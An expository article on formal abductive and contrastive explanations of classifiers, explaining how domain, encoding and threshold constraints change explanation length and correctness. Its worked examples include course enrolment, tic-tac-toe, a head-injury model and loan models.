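# Input constraints and out-of-distribution completions in formal explanations of classifiers

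## What a sufficient explanation guarantees, and for which inputs

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as the entries on a loan application or the grey levels of an image's pixels, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. A formal explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values alone guarantee that decision. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan, and a formal explanation names income and existing debt. Then the classifier refuses every application with the same income and debt, whatever else the form contains. The study of formal explanations is a branch of explainable AI that uses automated reasoning to prove claims about a model.

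Better-known methods estimate whether an explanation is sufficient instead of proving it. Anchors, for example, samples inputs to find a set of features that nearly settles the decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, compared their own proved explanations with heuristic ones and found that the heuristic ones were in most cases not sufficient for the prediction. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

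A formal explanation cannot fail in that way, because its guarantee covers every input that matches it. Those inputs include combinations of values that never occur in practice, and the explanation has to be long enough for the guarantee to hold for them too. Researchers have proposed several ways to restrict the guarantee to realistic inputs, all of which start from the unrestricted version.

### Definitions

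Write f for the classifier, v for the input to explain and c for the class that f assigns to v. The feature space is every combination of feature values that one can write down, realistic or not. Now choose a set S of features and fix them at the values they have in v. A completion is an input that keeps v's values on S and takes any values on the rest. The set S is sufficient if every completion receives class c:

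for all x in the feature space: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = c.

The set of all features is always sufficient, since its only completion is v itself, but it explains nothing. An abductive explanation is therefore defined as a sufficient set that is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. The name comes from logic, where abduction is the search for hypotheses that are consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entail an observation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the model as the theory, v's feature values as the hypotheses and the predicted class as the observation. Consistency always holds here because v is a completion of every S, so the guarantee always covers at least one input.

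A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question, why the classifier did not choose some other class. It is a subset-minimal set Y of features that, if allowed to change, can change the class:

there is an x in the feature space such that x agrees with v on every feature outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), who call abductive explanations "sufficient reasons", give an example from college admissions in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. Their classifier admits an applicant who passed the entrance exam and meets at least one of three further conditions, which are having applied before, a high grade average, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The decision to admit him has two abductive explanations, {exam, applied before} and {exam, work experience}. It also has two contrastive explanations,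 {exam} and {applied before, work experience}. He would have been rejected if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither applied before nor had work experience.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Each contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every abductive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, and Greg's grades appear in neither kind.

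### The solver's query

Nobody can check a statement about all completions by trying them one at a time, except in very small feature spaces. The usual method turns the statement round and looks for an input that would refute it:

find an x such that x agrees with v on S, and f(x) ≠ c.

A solver is a program that either finds an input meeting such conditions or proves that none exists. If it finds one, it returns "satisfiable" along with the input, which is a counterexample showing that S is not sufficient. If it proves that none exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", which guarantees that S is sufficient.

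For this to work, someone has to write f in a form the solver can handle. Decision trees and rule lists translate readily into logic. Neural networks take more effort. The common type consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use an encoding in which every unit contributes one linear equation and one yes/no choice. A unit in their worked example has the weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and its encoding is

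2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0; if z = 1 then y ≤ 0; if z = 0 then s ≤ 0.

In this encoding, y is the unit's output, s is the size of the negative part of the sum, and z indicates which of the two must be zero. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 the sum is −2, so z = 1, y = 0 and s = 2. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the sum is 4, so z = 0, y = 4 and s = 0. Once the solver has chosen a value of z for every unit, the whole network is a list of linear equations and inequalities. The values fixed by S add more equations, and the condition "another class scores higher than c" adds one inequality for each rival class. Standard linear programming can then determine whether a solution exists.

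These queries can take a long time because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of choices. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver delays each split as long as it can, and in their experiments many units never needed one. They proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which plain enumeration would involve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A later solver, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, first computes bounds on each unit's values, which often removes the choice. It can also attach a certificate to an "unsatisfiable" answer for a separate program to check, which is useful when the guarantee depends entirely on that answer. Even so, *Provably Explaining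 Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that such queries do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and that the solvers often work with numerical tolerances and time limits.

### Freeing one feature at a time

One query tests one set S. To find an abductive explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues use a simple deletion loop that takes m queries for m features. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in some order. For each one, the solver runs the query with that feature and all those freed earlier left free. If no counterexample exists, the feature stays free. If the solver finds one, the loop fixes the feature at its value in v again and keeps it in the explanation.

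A single pass is enough because fixing more features can only shrink the set of completions. A feature that the loop had to keep early on, when most other features were still fixed, will still be needed at the end, when fewer are fixed. But the loop must free features cumulatively. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features may each be irrelevant alone yet critical together. In Greg's case, with everything else fixed, neither his earlier application nor his work experience makes a difference on its own. A loop that checked the two separately would free both, and he could then be rejected.

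The order of the features therefore affects the result. The loop ends with {exam, work experience} if it frees the earlier application first, and with the other explanation if it frees the work experience first. Ignatiev and colleagues found the same effect in images of handwritten digits. When their loop went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the picture and kept the bottom, which they acknowledge gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network predicted that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave a different, equally correct explanation.

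The loop does not always find the smallest sufficient set either. Finding the smallest set is a harder problem, and the gain seems modest. On the 13-feature heart-statlog dataset, the loop's explanations averaged 8.13 features and took a mixed-integer linear programming solver 0.15 seconds each, while the smallest possible explanations averaged 7.09 features and took the same solver about a second each. On the digit images, the smallest set could not be found within an hour.

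Time limits can also leave unnecessary features in an explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) run the loop on a tumour classifier with nine features. The solver clears features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and runs out of time on features 7 and 9. The loop has to keep every feature it cannot clear, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. This is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal, since 7 and 9 may well be unnecessary.

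An explanation can be long because the solver did not finish, which faster solvers will help with, or because it found a counterexample that no one would ever encounter. Ignatiev and colleagues' digit explanations needed on average 64% of the 784 pixels, even though the network had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and only had to tell two digits apart. Part of the reason is presumably that a freed pixel may take any grey level independently of its neighbours. Nearly all completions are therefore fragments of a digit surrounded by noise, and the guarantee has to hold for those as well.

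### A census classifier with twelve inputs

A much smaller example shows the difficulty. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) takes its running example from the "adult" census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. We reduce it to three features, Sex (male, female), Relationship (husband, wife, other) and Hours (low, high), which give a feature space of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 inputs. Our invented classifier predicts high income, f = 1, exactly when Sex is male and Hours is high. The input to explain is v = (male, husband, high), so c = 1. With Sex first in the order, the deletion loop runs as follows.

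| Feature to free | Query: find an x with | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Relationship = husband, Hours = high, f(x) = 0 | (female, husband, high) | Sex stays fixed |
| Relationship | Sex = male, Hours = high, f(x) = 0 | none | Relationship becomes free |
| Hours | Sex = male, f(x) = 0 | (male, husband, low), among others | Hours stays fixed |

The result is {Sex, Hours}. Every order gives this result because f requires both values and ignores Relationship, so {Sex, Hours} is the only abductive explanation. Three inputs match it, and one of them, (male, wife, high), is as odd as the counterexample in the first row.

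In the first row, Relationship is fixed at husband and Hours at high, so the query considers only two completions, v and (female, husband, high). The loop keeps Sex at that step only because of the second completion. Had the loop freed Relationship first, the later query about Sex would also have found (female, wife, high), which is a possible input. {Sex} is a contrastive explanation of this decision, but (female, husband, high) is the only input that makes it one.

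### Should the female husband count?

Yu and colleagues argue that a formal method has to check all combinations of feature values to prove sufficiency, including those that realistically never appear. As a result, they say, "why" explanations are correct but may be longer than necessary, and "why not" explanations are suspect because the counterexamples behind them may be meaningless.

The two faults are not equally serious. A set that is sufficient for all completions is also sufficient for the realistic ones, so the only fault of the unconstrained definition on the abductive side is that its explanations may include more features than necessary. In return, the guarantee does not depend on the data distribution, because the query uses only f and v. It still holds if next year's applicants differ from last year's, a clerk mistypes a form, or someone constructs an input to deceive the classifier,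 as long as the classifier itself does not change. A guarantee that covered only realistic inputs would need a condition φ to specify which inputs are realistic, and f does not provide one.

Work on neural networks often narrows the guarantee in another way, by letting the free features move only a small distance ε from their values in v. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, favour this partly because unlimited changes can make explanations too coarse to be useful. However, limiting the distance does not ensure that the inputs are realistic. A small region around a photograph includes many copies of it with faint static added and excludes almost every other photograph. For categorical features, there is also no obvious distance between values such as "husband" and "wife".

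Whether the female husband should count seems to depend on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor checking whether the classifier treats women differently has good reason to count her, because she differs from v only in Sex and receives a different prediction. There is little reason to count her if the goal is the shortest description that separates this man from the people actually in the census. That second purpose requires stating which inputs are possible, and a proof that relies on the statement can fail wherever the statement is false.

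## Constraints stated by hand: course enrolment and tic-tac-toe

The most direct way to find out which inputs are possible is to ask a domain expert and write down the rules. For instance, doctors may know that nobody prescribes drugs A and B together. The explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" is then longer than necessary, because taking A already implies not taking B. Gorji and Rubin (2022) give this example in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* and point out that a rule this simple is easy to handle by eye, but an arbitrary logical formula is not. They therefore change the definition of an explanation so that existing solvers can handle the constraints.

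### Leaving the classifier undefined on impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin disregard the classifier's answers on impossible inputs. Given a constraint φ, they replace f with a partial function, which agrees with f on the inputs that satisfy φ and has no value anywhere else. A set S of fixed features is then sufficient under φ if

for all x in the feature space: if x agrees with v on S and x satisfies φ, then f(x) = c.

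A constrained explanation is a subset-minimal set with this property. The solver's query gains the same extra condition:

find an x such that x agrees with v on S, x satisfies φ, and f(x) ≠ c.

The deletion loop runs as before, except that the solver can no longer return an impossible input as a counterexample. The definition also requires v itself to satisfy φ, so every constrained explanation covers at least one possible input. Its guarantee therefore cannot hold vacuously, that is, only because no input meets its conditions.

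Gorji and Rubin justify the definition by four requirements:

1. Explanations depend on what f and φ mean, however someone writes them down.
2. They do not depend on how f classifies inputs that violate φ.
3. If φ excludes nothing, they are the same as Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reasons.
4. They leave out whatever φ already implies.

The second requirement matters most. If two classifiers agree on every possible input, no applicant or patient will ever see a difference between them, so their decisions should have the same explanations. The unconstrained definition does not ensure this, as a small example shows.

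### Shortlisting graduates

Gorji and Rubin imagine a company that uses a classifier to decide which computer science graduates to interview. The classifier has four yes/no features, which record whether a graduate took Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). It accepts anyone who took K and at least one of L and P. It also accepts anyone who took P and A but not L. It rejects everyone else.

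Gorji and Rubin take the university's three enrolment rules from *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014). Every student must take Probability or Logic. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability. Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. These rules allow only 9 of the 16 combinations of courses, and the classifier accepts 5 of those 9.

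| Courses taken | Explanations without the rules | Explanations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| P, A | {not L, P, A} | {not L, A} |
| K, P, A | {not L, P, A} and {K, P} | {not L, A} and {K} |
| L, K | {L, K} | {K} |
| L, K, P | {L, K} and {K, P} | {K} |
| L, K, P, A | {L, K} and {K, P} | {K} |

In the first row, the deletion loop tests whether it can free Probability while keeping "not L" and "A" fixed. Without the rules, the solver finds two counterexamples: a graduate who took only Artificial Intelligence and one who took it with Knowledge Representation. The classifier rejects both, but neither can exist, because both lack the Probability course that Artificial Intelligence requires. With the rules in the query, the solver finds no counterexample, so the loop removes Probability from the explanation.

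The graduate who took Logic (L) and Knowledge Representation (K) illustrates the second requirement. The unconstrained explanation includes L only because the classifier refuses people who took K with neither L nor P, combinations that the rules forbid. If the company switched to a classifier that accepts such people, no graduate's result would change, but the unconstrained explanation would shrink from {L, K} to {K}. The constrained explanation is {K} for both classifiers.

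The shorter explanation is true only as long as the university enforces its rules. Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints are hard, meaning that inputs that violate them never appear in any data. If a transfer student had only Knowledge Representation on her record, {K} would imply that she gets an interview, but the classifier would reject her. The unconstrained explanation {L, K} would still be correct, since it doesn't apply to her.

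A rule is also stronger than the observation that a combination has not occurred. Kisa and colleagues illustrate their method with a table of 100 students, none of whom took Logic, Probability and Artificial Intelligence without Knowledge Representation, although the rules allow this combination. Someone who mistook its absence from the table for a rule would obtain {A} as an explanation, because every student in the table who took Artificial Intelligence gets an interview. But the company's classifier rejects students with the missing combination, so the explanation would be wrong.

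### Why the shortest explanation never gets longer

In every row of the table, each unconstrained explanation contains a constrained one. Gorji and Rubin prove in a few steps that this always happens.

An unconstrained explanation S is sufficient for all completions, including those that satisfy φ, but it may no longer be minimal under φ. If it is not minimal, the deletion loop can start from S and free features until a subset-minimal set remains. That set is a constrained explanation contained in S.

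The shortest constrained explanation is therefore never longer than the shortest unconstrained one, and it can be much shorter. Take n yes/no features and a classifier that outputs yes only if all n are yes. Without a constraint, explaining a positive decision takes all n features. If φ requires that a yes on the first feature implies a yes on all the others, the first feature is enough.

The same argument works for any two constraints where one is stricter than the other, since a set that is sufficient under the looser constraint is also sufficient under the stricter one. Leaving a rule out of φ may therefore make the explanations longer than necessary, but they still hold for every possible input, whereas adding a false rule may make them false.

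### "φ implies f" and "φ and f"

Most existing tools require a classifier that returns a class for every input, so using them means assigning a class to the impossible inputs. For a positive decision, Gorji and Rubin count every impossible input as positive, which gives the function "φ implies f". This function equals 1 whenever x violates φ or f(x) = 1. A set S is sufficient for it exactly when each completion either violates φ or receives class 1, which is the constrained definition of sufficiency for f. The unconstrained explanations of "φ implies f" are therefore the constrained explanations of f.

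For a negative decision, the impossible inputs have to count as negative instead. They always get the same class as the decision being explained, so that none of them can be a counterexample.

Another option is to count every impossible input as negative, on the grounds that a combination of courses nobody can take does not deserve an interview. This gives the function "φ and f". An explanation of a positive decision then has to guarantee both that f returns 1 and that the input satisfies φ. For the graduate who took Logic and Knowledge Representation, {L, K} is no longer sufficient, because one of its completions adds Artificial Intelligence without Probability, and that combination now counts as negative. The only explanation is {L, K, not A}. It suggests that skipping Artificial Intelligence helped her, but the original classifier accepts anyone with Logic and Knowledge Representation,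 whether or not they took Artificial Intelligence. Explaining the same decision takes one feature under "φ implies f", two under f alone and three under "φ and f".

This order holds in general, though the lengths may be equal. A set that is sufficient for "φ and f" is also sufficient for f, since "φ and f" is positive only where f is. A set that is sufficient for f is also sufficient for "φ implies f". Every explanation of "φ and f" therefore contains an explanation of f, which contains a constrained explanation. Gorji and Rubin's study of a head-injury model includes a more extreme case.

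The functions "φ implies f" and "φ and f" are easy to confuse because the constrained query contains an "and". That "and" comes from negation, since a search for a refutation uses the negation of the function being tested. Negating "φ implies f" gives "φ and not f", which is true only for possible inputs that the classifier rejects. If the function were "φ and f", its negation would be "not φ, or not f", which any impossible input satisfies. The constraint therefore belongs in the query as an extra condition on x.

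For ordinary logical formulas, forming "φ implies f" takes time proportional to their length. Gorji and Rubin conclude that explaining with constraints is no harder than explaining without them, up to a polynomial factor. This requires f to be written in a form that can be combined efficiently with φ. A small decision tree combined with a complicated constraint is in general no longer a small decision tree, so the fast methods for trees no longer apply.

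Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, adopt Gorji and Rubin's definition and analyse how hard it is to compute explanations for trees. Without a constraint, finding one abductive explanation takes polynomial time. With an arbitrary constraint φ, the problem is NP-hard even for a tree with a single test, because deciding whether φ and the fixed features together determine the test's outcome is itself a hard problem in logic. Finding an explanation still takes polynomial time if φ is simple enough for a fast algorithm to decide which clauses (statements of the form "this or that or that") follow from it.

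### Rules of a game

Gorji and Rubin also tested the definition on a tree they trained on real data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991). The dataset lists all 958 boards on which a game can end if X moves first, and the task is to predict whether X has won. Each of the nine squares has two yes/no features, "holds an O" and "holds an X", and both are "no" for a blank square. The tree classified 93% of the held-out test boards correctly.

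The squares are numbered 0 to 8, row by row from the top left. The explanations are for a board with X on 0, 1 and 2 (the top row) and O on 6 and 8, which the tree correctly predicts is a win for X. Gorji and Rubin list every explanation by converting the tree and the constraint into decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no tests in a fixed order, and passing the diagram for "φ implies f" to an existing tool. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the number of explanations under three constraints. The number of boards that satisfy each constraint can be found by simple arithmetic.

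| Constraint φ | Boards that satisfy it | Explanations of this decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 262,144 | 8 |
| no square holds both marks | 19,683 | 11 |
| the same, and the players alternate with X first | 6,046 | 46 |

Four of the eight unconstrained explanations require only that certain squares do not hold an O. One of them is "no O on 0, 2, 4 or 7". Every line of three passes through at least one of those squares, so O cannot have won, but the game may have ended in a draw, with X O X in the top row, X X O in the middle and O X O at the bottom. That board matches the explanation, so the tree must wrongly call it a win for X. The explanation is true of the tree, and the error it reveals is on a real board.

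The other four explanations include the X's in the top row with superfluous conditions, as in "X on 0, 1 and 2, and no O on 0, 2 or 7". Once φ forbids two marks on a square, an X on 0 implies that there is no O there, and all four explanations reduce to "X on 0, 1 and 2, and no O on 7". The last condition remains because the tree has not quite learned the rule for winning. There is at least one board without doubled marks that has X's across the top row but that the tree does not classify as a win for X.

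The eight explanations have now become five, yet the total rises to 11. The increase seems to come from substitutions. "X on 0" implies "no O on 0", so it can replace that condition in any explanation, and the same is true for squares 1 and 2. Making these substitutions in the four explanations without X's gives six variants, which with the five make 11. The variants add nothing of interest, because each requires an X where a blank square would do and so covers fewer possible boards than the explanation it came from.

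### True because of the tree or because of the rules

The third constraint requires that there be as many X's as O's, or one more. Among the 46 explanations under this constraint is

squares 4, 5 and 7 are blank, and square 8 holds an O.

This explanation of why the tree predicts a win for X includes no square occupied by X. It is neither a subset nor a superset of any unconstrained explanation, so the constraint has produced a new explanation. It uses seven features, because each blank square takes two, while the shortest unconstrained explanations use four. The theorem allows this because it limits only the length of the shortest explanation.

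Gorji and Rubin read it to mean that if the board results from valid play and has these four squares, then X must have won. O cannot have won, because in a game of five moves O has moved only twice, and a draw is impossible because some squares are still blank. This is correct for finished games. Only four of them match the explanation, each with five marks on the board, and X won all four.

However, the constraint does not require the game to be over. It also allows unfinished games and games in which someone played on after a win, and with those included, 75 boards match the explanation. One has an X on square 0, an O on square 8 and nothing else. The explanation guarantees that the tree classifies this board as a win for X, along with 68 others on which X does not have three in a row. The explanation is true of the tree under the stated constraint, but "X must have won" does not follow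 from it without a further rule.

Even so, the rule about alternating moves excludes all but one of the boards that could have been counterexamples. With three squares blank, the board holds at most six marks. At most three of these are O's, and one of those is on square 8, so the rest of the board has at most two. The four unconstrained explanations without X's show that, if there is no O on 4, 5 or 7, the tree can predict something other than a win for X only when there are O's on 0 and 3, or on 0, 1 and 2. The second case needs four O's in total, which is too many. The first leaves exactly one board, with O on 0, 3 and 8 and X on 1, 2 and 6, which the tree also classifies as a win for X.

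Adding "the game is over" to φ would make the explanation depend even less on the tree. The four squares would then determine the winner by the rules of tic-tac-toe alone, so they would be sufficient for any classifier that classifies the four finished games correctly. The explanation would show why X won, but a user would learn almost nothing from it about how this particular tree decides. This follows from the second requirement, because a constrained explanation ignores f wherever φ fails, and a stricter φ therefore leaves less of the classifier's behaviour to explain.

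Constraints can also reduce the number of explanations. In the enrolment example, the graduate who took Logic, Knowledge Representation and Probability went from two explanations to one. But someone still has to decide which of the 46 explanations to show, and Gorji and Rubin offer no way to choose, arguing that any preference would need further assumptions. In *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) propose comparing explanations by the set of inputs each one covers. The choice matters most when some features are legally protected, because constraints can obscure a decision's dependence on a feature such as gender, as Cooper and Bousdira (2026) warn in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*. They propose calling a decision fair if at least one of its explanations contains no protected feature.

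## Constraints that follow from the encoding: a head-injury model and threshold tests

Some constraints follow from the way a program turns raw data into the classifier's features. If the program splits one answer into several yes/no features, those features depend on each other in every input it produces, even if the population of patients or applicants changes. Rules about course enrolment, by contrast, are claims about the world that a single transfer student can break. Gorji and Rubin's definition covers encoding constraints without any change. As with other constraints, leaving them out leads to longer explanations and impossible counterexamples.

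### A head-injury model

A one-hot code turns a category into yes/no features by giving each possible value its own feature and setting exactly one of them to yes. Gorji and Rubin use this code in a study of head injuries, where the variable Eye has four categories and so becomes four features, E1 to E4. The constraint φ then includes

(E1 or E2 or E3 or E4), and for each pair of them, not both.

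Without this condition, a solver may return a patient who is in all four categories at once, or in none.

The data come from CRASH, a trial of corticosteroids after significant head injury. Gorji and Rubin used the 6,945 cases with no missing values to build a decision tree that predicts whether a patient will have made a moderate or full recovery after six months, rather than having died or being severely disabled. The tree classified 75.69% of the test cases correctly. Its inputs are six yes/no variables and five categorical ones: age (7 categories), eye (4), motor (6), verbal (5) and pupils (3). One-hot coding turns these into 31 yes/no features with about 2.1 billion combinations, of which only 161,280, or about one in 13,000, satisfy φ.

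The tree predicts recovery for a patient in categories A1, E1, M5, V2 and P1. The table lists the explanations of this prediction and the number of literals in each. A literal is a single condition, such as "A1" or "not A6".

| Function explained | Explanation | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| f alone | not A6, not A7, M5, P1 | 4 |
| φ implies f | A1, M5, P1 | 3 |
| φ implies f | not A6, not A7, M5, P1 | 4 |
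| φ and f | A1, E1, M5, V2, P1, and "not" for every other category | 25 |

The patient's path through the tree has five literals because it also tests E1. The explanation in the last row needs all 25 one-hot features because it must also guarantee that the five codes are valid.

Gorji and Rubin found eight constrained explanations, or two if explanations that match exactly the same possible patients count as one. The eight come from three independent choices: "A1" or "not A6, not A7"; "M5" or "not" for each of the other five motor categories; and "P1" or "not P2, not P3". The two motor options match the same patients, as do the two pupil options, because ruling out all the other categories leaves only one. The longest explanation has nine literals and matches the same patients as the four-literal explanation "not A6, not A7, M5, P1".

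"A1" matches one age group and "not A6, not A7" matches five, so the three-literal explanation covers 1,280 possible inputs and the four-literal one covers 6,400. Gorji and Rubin report both, because preferring one would mean ranking brevity against generality. The shorter explanation saves a literal partly because of how age is encoded. Both explanations use the same original variables (age, motor category and pupils), but the longer one allows more ages. From the longer one, the patient's doctor can see that any age outside groups 6 and 7 would have led to the same prediction, which the shorter one doesn't show.

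A deletion loop would return one of the eight, depending on its order. Suppose it tries to free M5 before the other motor features. Those are still fixed at "no", so φ forces M5 to be "yes", the solver finds no counterexample, and the loop keeps five negative literals in place of one positive literal. Freeing the negative literals first avoids this. But for age, the same order leads to the narrower "A1". To get the four-literal explanation, the loop has to free A1 early and M5 and P1 late.

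Gorji and Rubin also compared the shortest explanations over 109,120 inputs. About 95% have an explanation with at most two literals. Among the remaining 5,440, adding the constraint lowers the share whose shortest explanation has five literals from 44% to 7% and raises the share whose shortest explanation has three from 27% to 56%.

### Is the list of categories complete?

"At most one category" is true by construction if the program stores a single value for each variable. "At least one" also assumes that the list of categories is complete. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* calls this a closed-world assumption and contrasts traffic lights with shirts. Data that contain red, yellow and green cover every traffic-light colour, but a shirt may well have a colour that the data do not contain.

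In the head-injury study, six of the eight explanations depend on the assumption. If φ required only "at most one", a patient could be in none of the listed motor categories, so ruling out the other five would no longer imply M5. The same applies to the pupil categories, so only the two explanations that contain both M5 and P1 would remain.

A gap in the list can easily occur in practice. *Theories*, a documentation page for PyXAI, a Python library for explaining tree-based models, declares the feature types in a dataset of credit card applications. For the categorical attribute A6, it lists the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, presumably because no applicant in the data has a 6. An applicant with a 6 would have "no" in all eight columns. If φ requires exactly one "yes", the guarantee does not cover this applicant, even though the encoder produced the input correctly and the classifier will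 return a decision.

### Threshold tests

Decision trees test numbers against thresholds. "Age above 50" implies "age above 30", but if the solver treats the tests as separate yes/no features, it may make the first true and the second false. A numerical attribute with k thresholds has 2ᵏ combinations of test results, of which only k + 1 are possible.

Using the original attributes as features would avoid the problem, since a person has only one age, but an explanation would then fix an attribute at its exact value. In an example from *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, an applicant with an income of $45,000 would learn that she got a loan because her income is $45,000. An explanation based on the tree's tests would give the reason as an income of at least $40,000, which covers many more people, but these tests are linked to one another.

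PyXAI uses a similar loan model, which grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least $30,000, and to anyone with at least $20,000 who has repaid an earlier loan. It refuses everyone else. The three tests are "income ≥ 30", "income ≥ 20" and "repaid", and φ requires that "income ≥ 30" implies "income ≥ 20". An applicant with an income of $18,000 who has not repaid a loan fails all three tests and is refused.

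| Explanations of the refusal | Without φ | With φ |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {income < 30, income < 20} and {income < 30, not repaid} | {income < 20} and {income < 30, not repaid} |
| Smallest contrastive | {income ≥ 30} | {income ≥ 30, income ≥ 20} and {income ≥ 20, repaid} |

The contrastive row lists the test results that would have to become true. Without φ, the deletion loop cannot free "income < 30" while "income < 20" stays fixed, because the solver finds a counterexample with an income that is both at least $30,000 and below $20,000. The contrastive explanation {income ≥ 30} relies on the same impossible person, since it changes only that test and leaves "income ≥ 20" false.

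The error also hides useful advice. When asked for the smallest contrastive explanations without φ, PyXAI returns only {income ≥ 30}, because reaching $30,000 counts as one change, while reaching $20,000 and repaying a loan counts as two. With φ, reaching $30,000 also counts as two changes, so PyXAI returns both options. The applicant learns that she could get the loan by earning $2,000 more and repaying a loan, instead of earning $12,000 more.

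Shortening contrastive explanations by hand can introduce a different error. Consider an applicant with an income of $35,000 who has repaid a loan. If only her income changes, she is refused once it falls below $20,000, which changes both income tests, "income ≥ 30" and "income ≥ 20". One cannot drop the second test from the explanation, even though the first implies it, because changing only "income ≥ 30" would put her income between $20,000 and $30,000, where she would still get the loan. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* warns of this error and proves that it cannot occur in subset-minimal abductive explanations, which contain nothing that φ makes redundant. For a contrastive explanation, one has to simplify the new values. Since "income < 20" implies "income < 30", "income < 20" is the part to keep.

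Real models have far more tests than this one. PyXAI's forest of 100 trees for the credit card data turns 14 attributes into 1,378 yes/no conditions. One explanation from this forest contains 16 of them, which PyXAI combines into statements about 13 attributes, such as "A3 is above 44 and at most 50".

### Which explanations remain easy to compute

The form of φ largely determines how hard it is to compute explanations. Threshold links and "at most one category" both consist of clauses with two literals, such as "not (income ≥ 30), or income ≥ 20". "At least one category" needs a longer clause when there are three or more categories. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* classifies eight explanation tasks for a single tree by the kind of constraint. The table combines tasks with the same results. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, "hard" that none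 exists unless P = NP, and "too many" that the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

| Task | No constraint | Two-literal clauses | Other constraints with fast inference | Any constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subset-minimal abductive explanation | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| One smallest abductive explanation | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| All abductive explanations | too many | too many | too many | too many |
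| One subset-minimal contrastive explanation | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| One smallest contrastive explanation | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| All contrastive explanations | fast | fast | too many | too many |

Two-literal clauses leave every task as easy as it was without a constraint. The reason is easiest to see for contrastive explanations. To change the decision, an input must reach a leaf with a different class, and the path to that leaf fixes the results of some tests. If a change makes one literal of a two-literal clause false, the other must be true to satisfy φ, which determines the next change. Each leaf therefore allows at most one minimal set of changes, so there are at most as many minimal sets as leaves.

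When a clause has three literals, ruling out one leaves a choice between the other two. Suppose a tree uses ten attributes, each with three possible values, and changes its decision only if all ten change value. Each attribute can change to either of two other values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contrastive explanations. If the lists of values are open, an attribute can lose its current value without taking another listed one, and there is only one contrastive explanation.

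The entry "hard" for finding one smallest contrastive explanation comes from a proof that uses a different kind of constraint, Horn clauses. These clauses have at most one positive literal and can express hierarchies, for instance that a rectangle that is also a diamond is a square. With such clauses, the task is hard even for a tree with a single test.

Random forests are harder to explain even without a constraint. In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) therefore look for sets of conditions that settle the outcome of a majority of the trees, each taken separately. They include links between thresholds and between categories, but reason about them only by unit propagation, which infers that a clause's remaining literal is true when all the others are false. This is fast, and it misses nothing when φ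 contains only threshold and one-hot constraints. It can miss consequences of a more complicated φ, and the explanation then keeps conditions it does not need.

Another way to deal with complicated models is to copy their behaviour into a single tree. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026) do this for boosted trees, which are sums of many small trees, in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*. Each correction copied from the boosted tree can make the single tree larger. They use the links between tests to skip impossible paths and to remove tests whose results follow from the rest of the path, and they find this simplification essential for limiting growth.

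Not every tool includes the links. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, compute explanations with a logic programming language. Their program for single trees follows both branches at every freed test and has no rule that connects two tests on the same attribute. For the refused applicant, it could return "income below 30 and income below 20". PyXAI users have to switch the links on by declaring which features are numerical, categorical or binary. CRIL, the French research centre behind the library, recommends doing so for contrastive explanations of boosted trees.

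### Writing the constraints for a solver

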